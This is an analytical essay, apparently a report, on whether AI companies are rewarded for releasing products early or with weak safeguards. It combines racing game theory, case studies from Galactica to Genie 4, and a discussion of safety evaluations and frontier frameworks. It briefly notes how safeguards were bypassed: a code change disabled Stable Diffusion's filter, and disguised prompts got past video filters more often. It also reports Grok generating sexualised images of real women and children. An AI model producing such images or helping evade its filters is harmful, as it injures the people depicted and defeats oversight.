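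*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that it is mostly good when people act without waiting for permission. The same arithmetic gives this view some support. If a release would be beneficial and each of five developers has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all five hold back is about 0.2 per cent. Beneficial releases are therefore rarely missed when any developer can act alone. Whether that is worth the extra harmful releases depends on how many proposed releases are harmful and how bad they are, which the formula doesn't measure.

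A careful developer can compensate by remembering that it will be the first to release only if it is more optimistic than all the others. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four agents in the same position should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. Competition discourages this caution, because one mistaken release puts the remaining four developers in the position of firm A after B has released early, where waiting earns only 2.

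### Whether competitors can hold back

Askell and colleagues don't think this outcome is inevitable. They identify five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety. It helps if companies trust one another, gain a lot from mutual restraint, and lose little by holding back alone. It also helps if a company gains little by abandoning restraint while others maintain it, and if all companies suffer when they all abandon it.

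Trust alone changes nothing in the original two-firm example, because each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does. Trust would matter if a firm that released early and alone earned 6 instead of 8, perhaps because customers are wary of a product that no other company will sell yet. With s still at one quarter, if B waits, A would get 5 by waiting and 4.5 by releasing. If B releases, A would get 2 by waiting and 3.5 by releasing. A should therefore wait if it is more than 75 per cent confident that B will wait too.

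Leaders of AI companies have described their situation similarly. Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause. They were talking about advanced AI in general, where the feared disasters are much larger than anything Genie 4 is likely to cause.

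Firms also have more reason to wait if they face the same choice with every new model. With the original payoffs and s at one quarter, A earns 6.5 instead of 5 in the round when it releases early, but B then stops waiting and both earn 3.5 in every later round. Waiting is the better policy if A gives each future round at least half the weight of the one before it. If s is one twentieth, A must give each round at least nine tenths of the weight of the previous one. Askell and colleagues accordingly warn that one-off games make cooperation look harder than it is.

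*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop, where progress risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm continues whatever the other does if the risk is low compared with the profits, but if the risk is high, each wants to stop only if its rival stops. When the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, they stop at a predictable point. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, they may race until disaster strikes, and they always do so if they have very little trust in each other's rationality.

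A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose that each firm's profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both race, that safety research moves at half the firms' maximum speed, and that the risk of disaster is constant once the technology gets ahead of safety research. Both firms then do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing only if that risk is at least about 10 per cent a year. Even above that level, racing can remain a stable outcome.

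Few people would put the chance of a disaster that wipes out the world-model business anywhere near 10 per cent a year. These results are therefore less reassuring for explorable worlds than for the superintelligent systems that prompted them. Most of the harms would hurt the companies too little to make them hold back. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier if firms also bore society's losses from a disaster, which is the role of s in the two-firm example.

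Other models differ on whether greater danger would discourage early deployment. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), increasing the catastrophic risk doesn't deter competitors, and they deploy early even when they expect to lose by it. This result probably differs from that of *Racing to Ruin* because competitors in the two models expect their own restraint to achieve different things. A firm that believes its rival will deploy anyway expects to face the shared danger whether or not it waits, so only the prize influences its choice.

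*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that self-interest could lead countries to prefer a moratorium. This depends largely on how much speed improves the chance of winning. If two rivals are evenly matched and only one races, at the paper's usual safety level for a racer (0.85), the paper's formula gives the racer about a 54 per cent chance of winning when the uncertainty parameter is 1. The chance rises to about 82 per cent when the parameter is 0.1 and luck matters much less. In the first case, racing adds about four percentage points to an even chance, which may not be worth a serious accident.

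Companies also have reasons to hurry besides rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the incentive to race into impatience for future profits, the danger that a developer imposes on others, and the contest itself. The first two would apply even to a company with no competitors, so Google might have sold access to Genie 3 too early even without Runway and Decart in the market.

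Informal truces depend on what rivals can observe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. World-model developers can see when a competitor opens its app to the public, but they can't easily see whether it spent the previous month testing its filters. They might therefore keep to an agreement about launch dates while quietly doing less of the work that the delay was meant to allow.

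## Whether risk-taking deployers have in fact been rewarded

Past releases offer a partial test of TBPN Digest's claim that the company taking the most risk wins. Since 2022, several AI companies have released image generators, chatbots and video apps earlier than their rivals or with looser safeguards, and the results of some of those releases are now clear. Each release can be judged by what risk the company took, what it gained and lost, and whether the gain lasted.

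### Why famous examples can mislead

People who argue for bold releases usually cite ChatGPT and rarely mention Galactica, a language model for scientists that Meta opened to the public on November 15, 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Users soon posted fluent but false scientific articles that Galactica had written, and Meta closed the demo after three days. Citing only the bold releases that became famous is survivorship bias, and it makes boldness look more profitable than it is.

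Judging risk-taking by the leading companies can greatly overstate its rewards. Suppose 100 start-ups release risky products. Two of them gain $10 billion each, and the other 98 lose $250 million each. The winners gain $20 billion in total and the losers lose $24.5 billion, so the average start-up loses $45 million. Yet a list of the leading companies a few years later would include the two winners and none of the 98 failures.

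People can also easily credit a bold release for success that came from a good product. If a company's product is better than its rival's and also comes out first, observers can't tell from its success which of the two mattered. The ideal test would compare the same product released early and late, or with weak and strong filters. Companies seldom run that test in public, so real comparisons are rougher.

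### Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures, on April 6, 2022. It admitted a few hundred testers at first and kept the model on its own servers. In July it began inviting a million people from its waiting list.

On August 22 the British start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a competing image generator. Researchers at LMU Munich and Runway, which now makes GWM Worlds 2, had developed it with computing power from Stability AI. Anyone with a good gaming graphics card could run it, and a small change to the code switched off the filter for sexual images. OpenAI dropped its waiting list 37 days after the release. It attributed the decision to better safety systems and what it had learned from users, though the new competitor may also have played a part.

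Stability AI gained quickly, raising $101 million by October at a valuation of about $1 billion. Other people bore much of the harm. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using freely downloaded image models to make child sexual abuse images on their own computers. Getty Images and a group of artists sued Stability AI, although the High Court in London rejected most of Getty's claim in November 2025.

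Users benefited for much longer than the company did. Anyone could build on Stable Diffusion without paying Stability AI, and many did. The company ran short of money, its founder resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and new investors rescued it that summer. Several of the model's creators left and founded a competitor, Black Forest Labs. OpenAI, which had been more careful, later reached a far larger audience. More than 130 million people used ChatGPT's new image generator in the first week after its release in March 2025.

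Stability AI might have struggled with a closed model too, since it spent heavily and had few reliable sources of income. Stable Diffusion also attracted users for reasons other than risk. It was free and worked offline, and hobbyists could retrain it on their own pictures. Publishing the weights made it a better product for them, but also a riskier one.

Runway, which had taken part in the open release of Stable Diffusion, published an updated version of the model in October 2022, and Stability AI briefly asked the hosting site to remove it. Runway then built its business on video models that it runs for paying customers, so it evidently thought that keeping control of its models was better business than releasing them.

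### ChatGPT, Bard and the chatbots Google kept back

Google demonstrated the chatbots Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021 without opening either to the general public. On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT free to anyone who signed up, while warning that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. A million people joined in five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

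Google's caution had a commercial motive. That December, CNBC reported that Google executives had told staff that wrong answers would damage the company's reputation more than a start-up's. In the two-firm example, this means Google expected to bear a larger share of the harm, so the same release was less attractive to it.

Google then hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. The announcement included a sample answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8 per cent on February 8, wiping about $100 billion off the company's value before the public could use Bard. The hurried announcement had gained Google little, but by mid-May the shares were above their earlier price.

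OpenAI's setbacks from ChatGPT came later and more slowly. Italy's data protection authority forced it to suspend the service there for about a month in 2023. Newspapers and authors sued over training data, and families of users who had killed themselves also sued. These setbacks were small compared with what OpenAI gained. It reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, nearly three years after launch.

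ChatGPT is the strongest case for releasing early, but it doesn't show that the least careful company was the most successful. ChatGPT was easy to use, and in some respects it was better guarded than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, because OpenAI had trained it on human feedback to follow instructions and decline some harmful requests. GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020 with less of this training, and had a much smaller audience. OpenAI also held back GPT-4 for about seven months after finishing the main training in August 2022, partly for safety work.

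OpenAI's lead has also proved less secure than the enthusiasts expected. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* describes GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's "code red" response to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Google, which had waited to deploy, used the same phrase internally three years earlier, after ChatGPT appeared.

### The Sora app

OpenAI took more obvious risks with its video app, Sora, which it launched by invitation on September 30, 2025. Copyright owners initially had to opt out to keep their characters out of videos, and users were soon making videos of dead celebrities. According to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), OpenAI cracked down on depictions of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Michael Jackson only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union.

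Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT and topped Apple's charts. Downloads peaked at about 3.33 million in November, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI is shutting down TikTok-like Sora app* (2026). They fell by 32 per cent in December, when most apps do well. Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, a law firm's summary of an interview with one of its lawyers, puts the fall from November to February at about 66 per cent, which implies roughly 1.1 million downloads in February.

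Downloads measure new users, so they usually fall once the most eager people have joined. Figures for continuing use are more informative. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora grew to about a million users, then dropped to around 500,000 and never recovered.

For a few months, OpenAI's loose approach to copyright seemed to have been rewarded. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI video and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, so a company might have concluded that using other people's characters first was a good way to start negotiations. But the agreement collapsed when OpenAI announced Sora's closure on March 24, 2026, and a source told Axios that no money had changed hands. Disney wouldn't have received a cash fee for the licence anyway. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for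 Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes the deal as entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares. Michael Traube, the lawyer Hughes Hubbard interviewed, speculated that OpenAI might have deliberately delayed the investment paperwork once a shutdown looked likely.

Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, or $2 per user per day at 500,000 users. If that daily cost held for all 175 days between the launch and the closure announcement, Sora cost about $175 million in total. Hughes Hubbard gives its lifetime revenue as $1.4 million to $2.1 million, which is around 1 per cent of that total. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* notes that ChatGPT's paid plans also included Sora, and the revenue figure may not include any share of those subscriptions, so the comparison probably understates Sora's revenue a little.

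OpenAI initially gave no public reason for closing Sora. According to an internal memo described in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI made the related decision to keep Sora out of ChatGPT because it needed the computing power elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal's account emphasises competition from Anthropic, which pushed OpenAI to move its limited computing power to coding and business products. It also mentions copyright problems and staff concerns that low-quality videos would harm OpenAI's brand. 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day* gives the closing dates as April 26, 2026 for the app and September 24 for the programming interface.

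OpenAI's gain from Sora didn't last, but looser safeguards were probably not the main reason. Sora with stricter safeguards would have used just as many chips, and people might have tired of it just as quickly. OpenAI had also tightened the rules by the end. Mitchell's account, published the day after the closure announcement, lists blocks on most depictions of public figures and default limits on how long teenagers could scroll. The app's decline doesn't show that these restrictions drove users away, because the app was also newest when it was least restricted and most popular.

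### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. They could ask for this in a public reply to a woman's own post, so she and her followers might see the result. Some images showed children. Elon Musk's company xAI, which developed Grok and owned X, had promoted Grok as less restricted than its competitors.

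The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The estimate covers all sexualised images, so some may not have shown real people.

On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Critics objected that xAI was now charging for the abuse instead of stopping it. Five days later X announced a block on editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in February.

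Grok attracted users during the scandal. The Washington Post, citing the research firm Sensor Tower, reported that average daily downloads in the first weeks of January were about 70 per cent higher than in the same weeks of December. Publicity of any kind could have caused some of that increase. xAI also announced a $20 billion funding round on January 6, and in February Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Neither deal shows that weak filters were rewarded, because investors had negotiated the funding while the scandal was just beginning, and Musk controlled both companies in the SpaceX deal.

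Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general all opened investigations in January, and several of the people depicted sued. None of the investigations had produced a fine by the end of February. Regulators work slowly, so this is little evidence of how much the company will eventually pay, but it does show that any fines will come well after the extra downloads, which the company gained within days. Most of the harm fell on the women and children in the pictures.

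### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

A fair test must also include a company that held back. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. On June 9 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

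Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. The delay gave the selected organisations time to repair software before ordinary customers could use a model of this class, and it gave Anthropic time to build its safeguards. Anthropic may also have benefited commercially, because having a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity and the selected organisations were potential customers.

How much the delay protected anyone depends on how dangerous the model was. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical improvement in finding flaws was less clear. If Anthropic's rivals were following the trend, Anthropic could wait two months and still be about five months ahead in exploiting flaws. A company only one month ahead would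 have lost its lead by waiting that long.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have suffered badly from not selling Mythos Preview to everyone in April. In August it reportedly offered $6 billion for Decart, the company behind Oasis (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*), and it was still one of the leading developers at the end of the year. The case shows that a developer can briefly delay a release without serious harm to its business, though we can't tell from it how much Anthropic would have earned from a general release in April.

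### From 177 days to 22

Google's releases of Genie allow a closer comparison, because the company and the type of product stayed the same. Google DeepMind previewed Genie 3 on August 5, 2025, and Rivas and colleagues announced access for paying adults in the United States 177 days later, on January 29, 2026. Google DeepMind previewed Genie 4 on October 27, 2026, and Ultra subscribers received it on November 18. That wait of 22 days was about an eighth as long. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) announced API access on November 19.

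In the first interval, Google waited almost six months despite warnings that rivals could benefit. TBPN Digest had named Decart and World Labs as companies that could exploit the delay, but neither took over the consumer market. By the time Genie 4 went on sale, AMD had agreed to buy World Labs, and Amazon was negotiating for Decart's staff and optimisation software. Google may have lost some sales and publicity by waiting, but it kept its market position.

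Rivalry could still explain why Google moved faster the second time. Runway was offering a comparable product, and OpenAI had moved Sora's researchers to long-term work on world models. Google's decision to give developers access fits this explanation especially well, since game studios are the customers least likely to switch later. But these facts show only that Google had rivals, not that it cut short any test because of them.

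Experience explains more of the difference. In August 2025 Google had a model but no public app. By November 2026 it had run Project Genie for 293 days, opened it to Ultra subscribers outside the United States, and dealt with the Nintendo imitations. It could reuse the app's accounts, age rule, filters and reporting system. Rivas and colleagues said they launched the app to learn how people would use world models, and by November Google had evidence of that use.

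The size of the November update also suggests that Google had planned it before the October preview. らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), a Japanese news item that quotes Google's announcement, lists upgrades to Genie 3, the world-building agent and a community gallery, as well as Genie 4 itself. Google is unlikely to have designed and built all of that in three weeks. The 22 days therefore run only from the public announcement to the release, and Google may have tested the model for months before announcing it.

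More computing capacity probably helped too. Google told Bellan in January that sessions longer than 60 seconds would use much more computing power and add little to what it learned. 凤凰网 reports that Google raised the limit for Genie 3 to three minutes in November. If the number of sessions stayed the same and everyone used the full time, this would take three times as much computing power. Google must have acquired more chips, found a more efficient way to run the model, or decided that the extra computing was now worthwhile.

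But the waiting list for Pro subscribers and the caps on developers' sessions suggest that capacity was still scarce. A company trying to capture as many users as possible would have wanted to admit them all. Charging developers by the minute also let Google avoid the problem OpenAI had with Sora, where keen users cost the company large sums that their payments didn't cover.

The most likely explanation is that experience and new capacity made a quick release feasible. Competition may have influenced the date, but there is less evidence for this. None of the evidence establishes that Genie 4 had less safety testing than Genie 3.

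### What buyers paid for in world-model companies

Decart seems at first to be a clear example of a company rewarded for taking a risk. It published a small version of Oasis in 2024, while Google was still keeping Genie in its laboratory, and claimed a million users for the online game within days. By May 2026 investors valued the company at nearly $4 billion. In November Amazon agreed to pay a reported $7.5 billion for its technology and staff.

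Amazon was buying Decart's optimization software, however, rather than its world models. Dina (2026), in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*, reports that the deal covers the Decart Optimization Stack, which makes AI models run faster and more cheaply on different chips. Decart claims the software can cut the cost of some neural networks a hundredfold, and Amazon wants to use it with its own Trainium chips. Deutscher names Decart's two newest world models, Lucy 2.5 and Oasis 3, among the assets left out.

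Oasis may have helped Decart indirectly. A game that generates every frame live is a persuasive demonstration of fast software, and the publicity probably helped with fundraising. But a closed demonstration could have shown the same speed. Amazon's stated reasons for the deal don't suggest that it paid for open weights, a lead in users or a willingness to skip tests.

Decart's founders haven't yet received their full reward. According to Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026), Amazon will pay in shares, depending on whether the company meets targets over five years. The three founders stand to receive $4.8 billion, most of it in the later years, but must stay all five years to collect the full amount. The deal also needed regulatory approval.

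Decart had already moved away from the product that made it famous. The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026) describes Oasis as a tool for robotics and self-driving tests. Decart's founders and research team are going to Amazon, and it is unclear who will develop the models that remain or maintain their safeguards.

World Labs reached a similar price by a different route. It sold Marble, a service that turns text, pictures or video into 3D worlds. In September 2026 AMD, which makes AI chips, agreed to buy the company for about $8.2 billion in shares. Dina (2026), in *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*, reports that World Labs had raised $1 billion in February from investors including AMD and its rival Nvidia. AMD expected to complete the purchase by the end of 2026, subject to regulatory approval.

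AMD's reasons resemble Amazon's. It expects World Labs' knowledge of models to help it plan future chips, and the two companies had worked together since the previous year on running models efficiently on AMD's hardware. The deal should also help AMD compete with Nvidia in robotics and self-driving cars, according to *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026). Li's reputation presumably affected the price too. Before cofounding World Labs, she led the work on ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped make modern image recognition possible.

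Decart, which had published a model's weights, sold for slightly less than World Labs, which was better known for a paid service. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, particularly when one sale excluded the world models and the other included them. But the comparison weakens any argument that cites Decart's price as evidence that openness is rewarded.

Runway has also raised large sums without publishing its world models' weights. In February 2026 it raised $315 million at a valuation of $5.3 billion, partly to develop those models. It already had a business selling video tools to film-makers and advertisers, so it isn't possible to tell from the valuation how much investors think explorable worlds are worth. Its research preview of GWM Worlds 2 is too recent to have a measurable effect on Runway's income.

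The open-weight developers are even harder to judge. Skywork AI belongs to the Chinese technology company Kunlun Tech, and Robbyant to Ant Group, so neither has a sale price that would show what its world model earned. Their releases may help them recruit researchers, or help Robbyant sell robots. Download counts would be a poor measure of either benefit, because someone who runs LingBot-World at home pays Robbyant nothing, and one download by a robotics company could matter more than a thousand by hobbyists.

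### Why falling game shares don't measure Google's reward

Game companies' shares fell the day after Project Genie opened, Unity's by 24 per cent. The falls are better evidence of how worried investors were about those companies than of how much Google gained, which people sometimes take them to show.

Some of any day's movement has nothing to do with the news in question. Financial researchers therefore estimate an abnormal return, AR:

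AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

Here R is the share's actual return, Rₘ is the return on the whole market, β is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. Suppose the market fell 1 per cent, α was zero, and Unity normally moved twice as much as the market. Unity's expected return would have been −2 per cent, leaving an abnormal return of −22 per cent. The calculation removes the movement of the market, but it can't separate the effect of Genie from that of other news about Unity or games on the same day.

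Even if the loss were measured perfectly, it would not equal a gain for Google. If investors thought generated worlds would make game engines cheaper, players and small studios might get most of the benefit. If they expected several companies to sell such worlds, competition would limit what any of them could charge. A couple of minutes in a Genie world is far from a replacement for *Grand Theft Auto*, and if investors had simply panicked, there was no gain for anyone.

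Alphabet's own share price would be a more direct measure, but not a very helpful one. The company was worth roughly $4 trillion in January, so if game companies had lost $15 billion in value and all of it had moved to Alphabet, its shares would have risen by less than 0.4 per cent, which is an ordinary daily movement. Genie's revenue from subscriptions and developers, minus the cost of running it, would be a much better measure, but Google doesn't publish either figure separately.

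The falls also don't measure a reward for risk-taking. Google had shown what Genie 3 could do almost six months earlier, so the January release was slow by TBPN Digest's standards. Investors mainly learned that customers could now use the model, and perhaps that Google was serious about selling it. They might have reacted the same way to a version with strict copyright filters.

### What the cases support

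| Case | Risk taken or avoided | Gain | Cost to the company | Did the gain last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | Public demonstration of an unreliable model | Brief attention | Criticism; withdrawal after three days | No |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Open weights and a removable filter | $101 million in funding; wide use | Lawsuits; others could use the model for free | For users, yes; for Stability AI, only partly |
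| ChatGPT, 2022 | Free public access despite known errors | An estimated 100 million users in two months | Temporary suspension in Italy; lawsuits | Yes, though Google has narrowed the gap |
| Bard, 2023 | Hurried announcement | Little | About $100 billion in market value, recovered in months | No clear gain to keep |
| Sora app, 2025 | Loose rules on likeness and copyright | Millions of downloads; a Disney deal | About $1 million a day | No |
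| Grok's image editing, 2025–26 | Weak limits on sexualised images | A rise in downloads | Temporary national blocks, investigations, lawsuits | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Avoided risk by limiting access | Time to repair software and build safeguards | About two months of general sales | Anthropic stayed among the leaders |
| Genie 3, 2025–26 | Avoided some risk by waiting 177 days | Advice from testers | Delayed sales | Google kept its place |
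| Genie 4, 2026 | Wider access after 22 days | Earlier sales to subscribers and developers | Not yet clear | Too early to judge |
| Decart's Oasis, 2024–26 | Open weights for a small model | Publicity | Gave up control of the published copy | The later sale excluded the world models |

The evidence supports the modest claim that taking risks brings a deployer some benefit. Most of the risky releases brought users, money or at least publicity, often within days. The benefit from Galactica and Bard was very small.

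The claim that risk-taking beats caution on average remains unproven. Of the six bold releases of chatbots, images and video in the table, only ChatGPT gave its developer a clear and lasting lead. If those six were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 0.4 to 64 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because the six are among the best-known releases of the period, not a random sample. A proper test would list every comparable release before anyone knew the results, rate how risky each was, and check what it had earned after, say, three years.

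The most aggressive deployer does not reliably win. Stability AI published its model when OpenAI wouldn't, and OpenAI ended up with the larger business. Sora was popular early on but still failed. Google ignored demands to release Genie 3 immediately and still had one of the two most prominent explorable-world products in December 2026. Google could afford to wait because it had other income. For a start-up with six months of cash and no other income, an early release may be the only way to stay in business, even if most companies that try it fail.

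## Whether evaluation and company rules can offset the pressure

A start-up that needs to release early to survive will spend little on tests that nobody outside the company sees. A test can change its decision to release only if the company would lose more by failing it than it would gain by releasing early.

In the two-firm example, a firm does better by releasing early whenever sH, the harm it bears itself, is smaller than the head-start gain g. Suppose an outside laboratory now tests every product at launch, and a failure costs the developer K, perhaps because customers cancel. An unsafe product fails with probability d, and a safe one fails by mistake with probability f. Finishing the safety work first then pays whenever:

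sH + (d − f)K > g

As before, let g be 3, H be 6 and s be one quarter. The firm bears 1.5 units of harm, so the test has to add more than 1.5. If the test catches 80 per cent of unsafe products and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones, K must exceed about 2.1. If it catches only 30 per cent of unsafe products, K must exceed 7.5, which is nearly everything a firm earns by releasing alone.

A useful test therefore has to meet four conditions. It must be valid, meaning that unsafe products fail it much more often than safe ones. Outsiders must be able to see the results, because customers can't act on results they don't know. The results must be comparable, because scores from different sets of prompts don't much help a game studio choose between Google and Runway. And failing must have a consequence, because otherwise K is zero and the developer's decision stays the same.

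### Staged access, from GPT-2 to Genie 4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It first published a small version with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

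OpenAI's partners used those nine months for research. A Cornell team found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so releasing the full model added little danger from more believable text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, though skilled use of GPT-2 for spam would have been hard to detect.

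The staging also depended on nobody else releasing the same model. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. After that, OpenAI could no longer delay public access to a model of that size by withholding its own.

Google staged Genie's release by giving the same model to more and more people, whereas OpenAI released more capable versions to everyone. Google's approach can reveal how people use a product and which faults are common, but testers chosen by the company are a poor sample of the public. An academic or film-maker with early access has a reputation to protect and probably wants to be invited back. Someone who wants to harass a former partner will try things that such testers won't. An uneventful preview is therefore weak evidence about deliberate abuse, and a small group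 will also miss most rare faults.

A preview works as a test only if a bad result can delay the next stage. On its Genie 4 page, Google DeepMind says it gave the model to trusted testers first to get early feedback, but it doesn't say what results the model needed for wider release. Google opened the programming interface a day after subscribers got access, so it can't have learned much from their use before then. It may have had strict internal criteria, but outsiders can't see them or compare them with Runway's.

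### Published safety results

Developers usually publish safety results in a model card, a summary of a model's uses, limits and tests. Google DeepMind directs readers of its safety page to model cards and fuller safety reports, and in July 2026 it listed those for Gemini 3 Pro. The Genie 4 page instead has a short section on responsibility, where Google DeepMind describes "internal rigorous safety evaluations" and guardrails consistent with those on its other models but gives no results. Readers can't tell how many sessions the evaluators ran, whether they changed scenes gradually with mid-session prompts, or how often something harmful appeared. The Genie 3 announcement didn't include these details either.

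Google has published model cards for image generators and for the video generator Veo 3, so the format itself isn't the obstacle. But in the card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google gave several content-safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers can learn from such results that a model has improved by a tenth without knowing whether it fails once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand.

OpenAI went further in the system card it published when it launched Sora 2 in September 2025. It reported that its safeguards stopped 98.4 per cent of attempts to make sexual content with a real person's likeness. It also reported how often they blocked harmless requests, which matters because a system that blocked every request would otherwise get a perfect score. If real attempts resembled OpenAI's test prompts, a million of them would produce 16,000 such videos.

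Those figures measured how well Sora enforced OpenAI's rules, which were themselves part of the problem. OpenAI initially allowed videos of historical figures, so the filter could let through an insulting clip of Martin Luther King Jr. and still be scored as correct. An outside evaluator would have to decide which scenes are harmful without relying on the developer's policy.

Scores also depend heavily on the prompts. In the tests by Potter and colleagues, Amazon's Nova Reel let through disguised requests almost three times as often as direct ones, and Amazon could truthfully have published either rate. Developers of live worlds can also choose whether to count frames or sessions. Suppose a prohibited image appears for a quarter of a second in one of 100 two-minute sessions. The developer could report that 99.998 per cent of frames were clean, even though the image appeared in 1 per cent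 of sessions.

Outsiders can now run such tests because Google sells access to Genie 4 by the minute. At the reported price, a two-minute session costs about $12. If 3,000 sessions produced no failures, a tester could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 fails with that mix of prompts and actions. Those sessions would cost about $36,000 and, if each counts as one request, would take three days at the highest reported request limit or 60 days at the lowest. Distinguishing a service that fails in 1 per cent of sessions from one that fails in 2 per cent would take about 2,300 sessions on each.

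These sums are small for a large company or a government institute. Getting permission may be harder, because Google forbids users of its app to knowingly generate certain kinds of content, which testers have to attempt. A developer could solve this by exempting approved researchers, and could also promise in advance to suspend mid-session prompts if those researchers found failures above a stated rate. Without such a promise, even an excellent test will have consequences only if someone else acts on the results.

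### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

The largest AI companies have already made such promises for a few extreme dangers in frontier safety frameworks, which are written rules linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, centers on the critical capability level, the point at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google added no protections.

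Google sets these levels in four areas. Three concern the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for harmful manipulation. The fourth concerns AI that speeds up AI research, together with misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. If a model reaches one of the misuse levels, Google must improve its safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can't release the model to outsiders until its internal reviewers accept that argument. In this version, Google also set some lower levels for harms that would be significant but not severe.

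Few of the harms that people fear from explorable worlds come close to these levels:

| Harm from an interactive world model | Nearest area in Google's framework | Would it trigger the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied games and characters | None | No |
| Sexual images of real people or children | None | No |
| Fake footage of a real place | Harmful manipulation | Only if it could change beliefs in high-stakes settings on a severe scale |
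| Live imitation of a relative to obtain money | Harmful manipulation | Probably not, unless the model could do this systematically on a severe scale |
| A persuasive companion with long sessions | Harmful manipulation | Possibly, with a future model |
| A robot accident caused by a faulty simulation | None | No |

Google's manipulation level is the only one that an interactive world model could plausibly reach. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations over the course of its interactions, and severe additional harm would reasonably result. Google measures that additional harm against a world without generative AI, so it can't dismiss a persuasive character just because chatbots already exist. But Google calls the level exploratory, and a two-minute Genie 4 session falls far short of it.

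It is also unclear whether Google treats Genie as a frontier model, a term Google DeepMind uses for its "most powerful foundation models". Google may well have assessed the Gemini models that help run Genie 4, but a finding that Gemini can't help someone build a weapon isn't evidence about the images Genie generates. A footnote in the framework also lets Google skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, so a preview can come before that assessment.

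Google says in the framework that its wider responsibility practices deal with the other harms. But the framework sets no levels for those harms, so an outsider can't check whether an evaluation result should have stopped a release.

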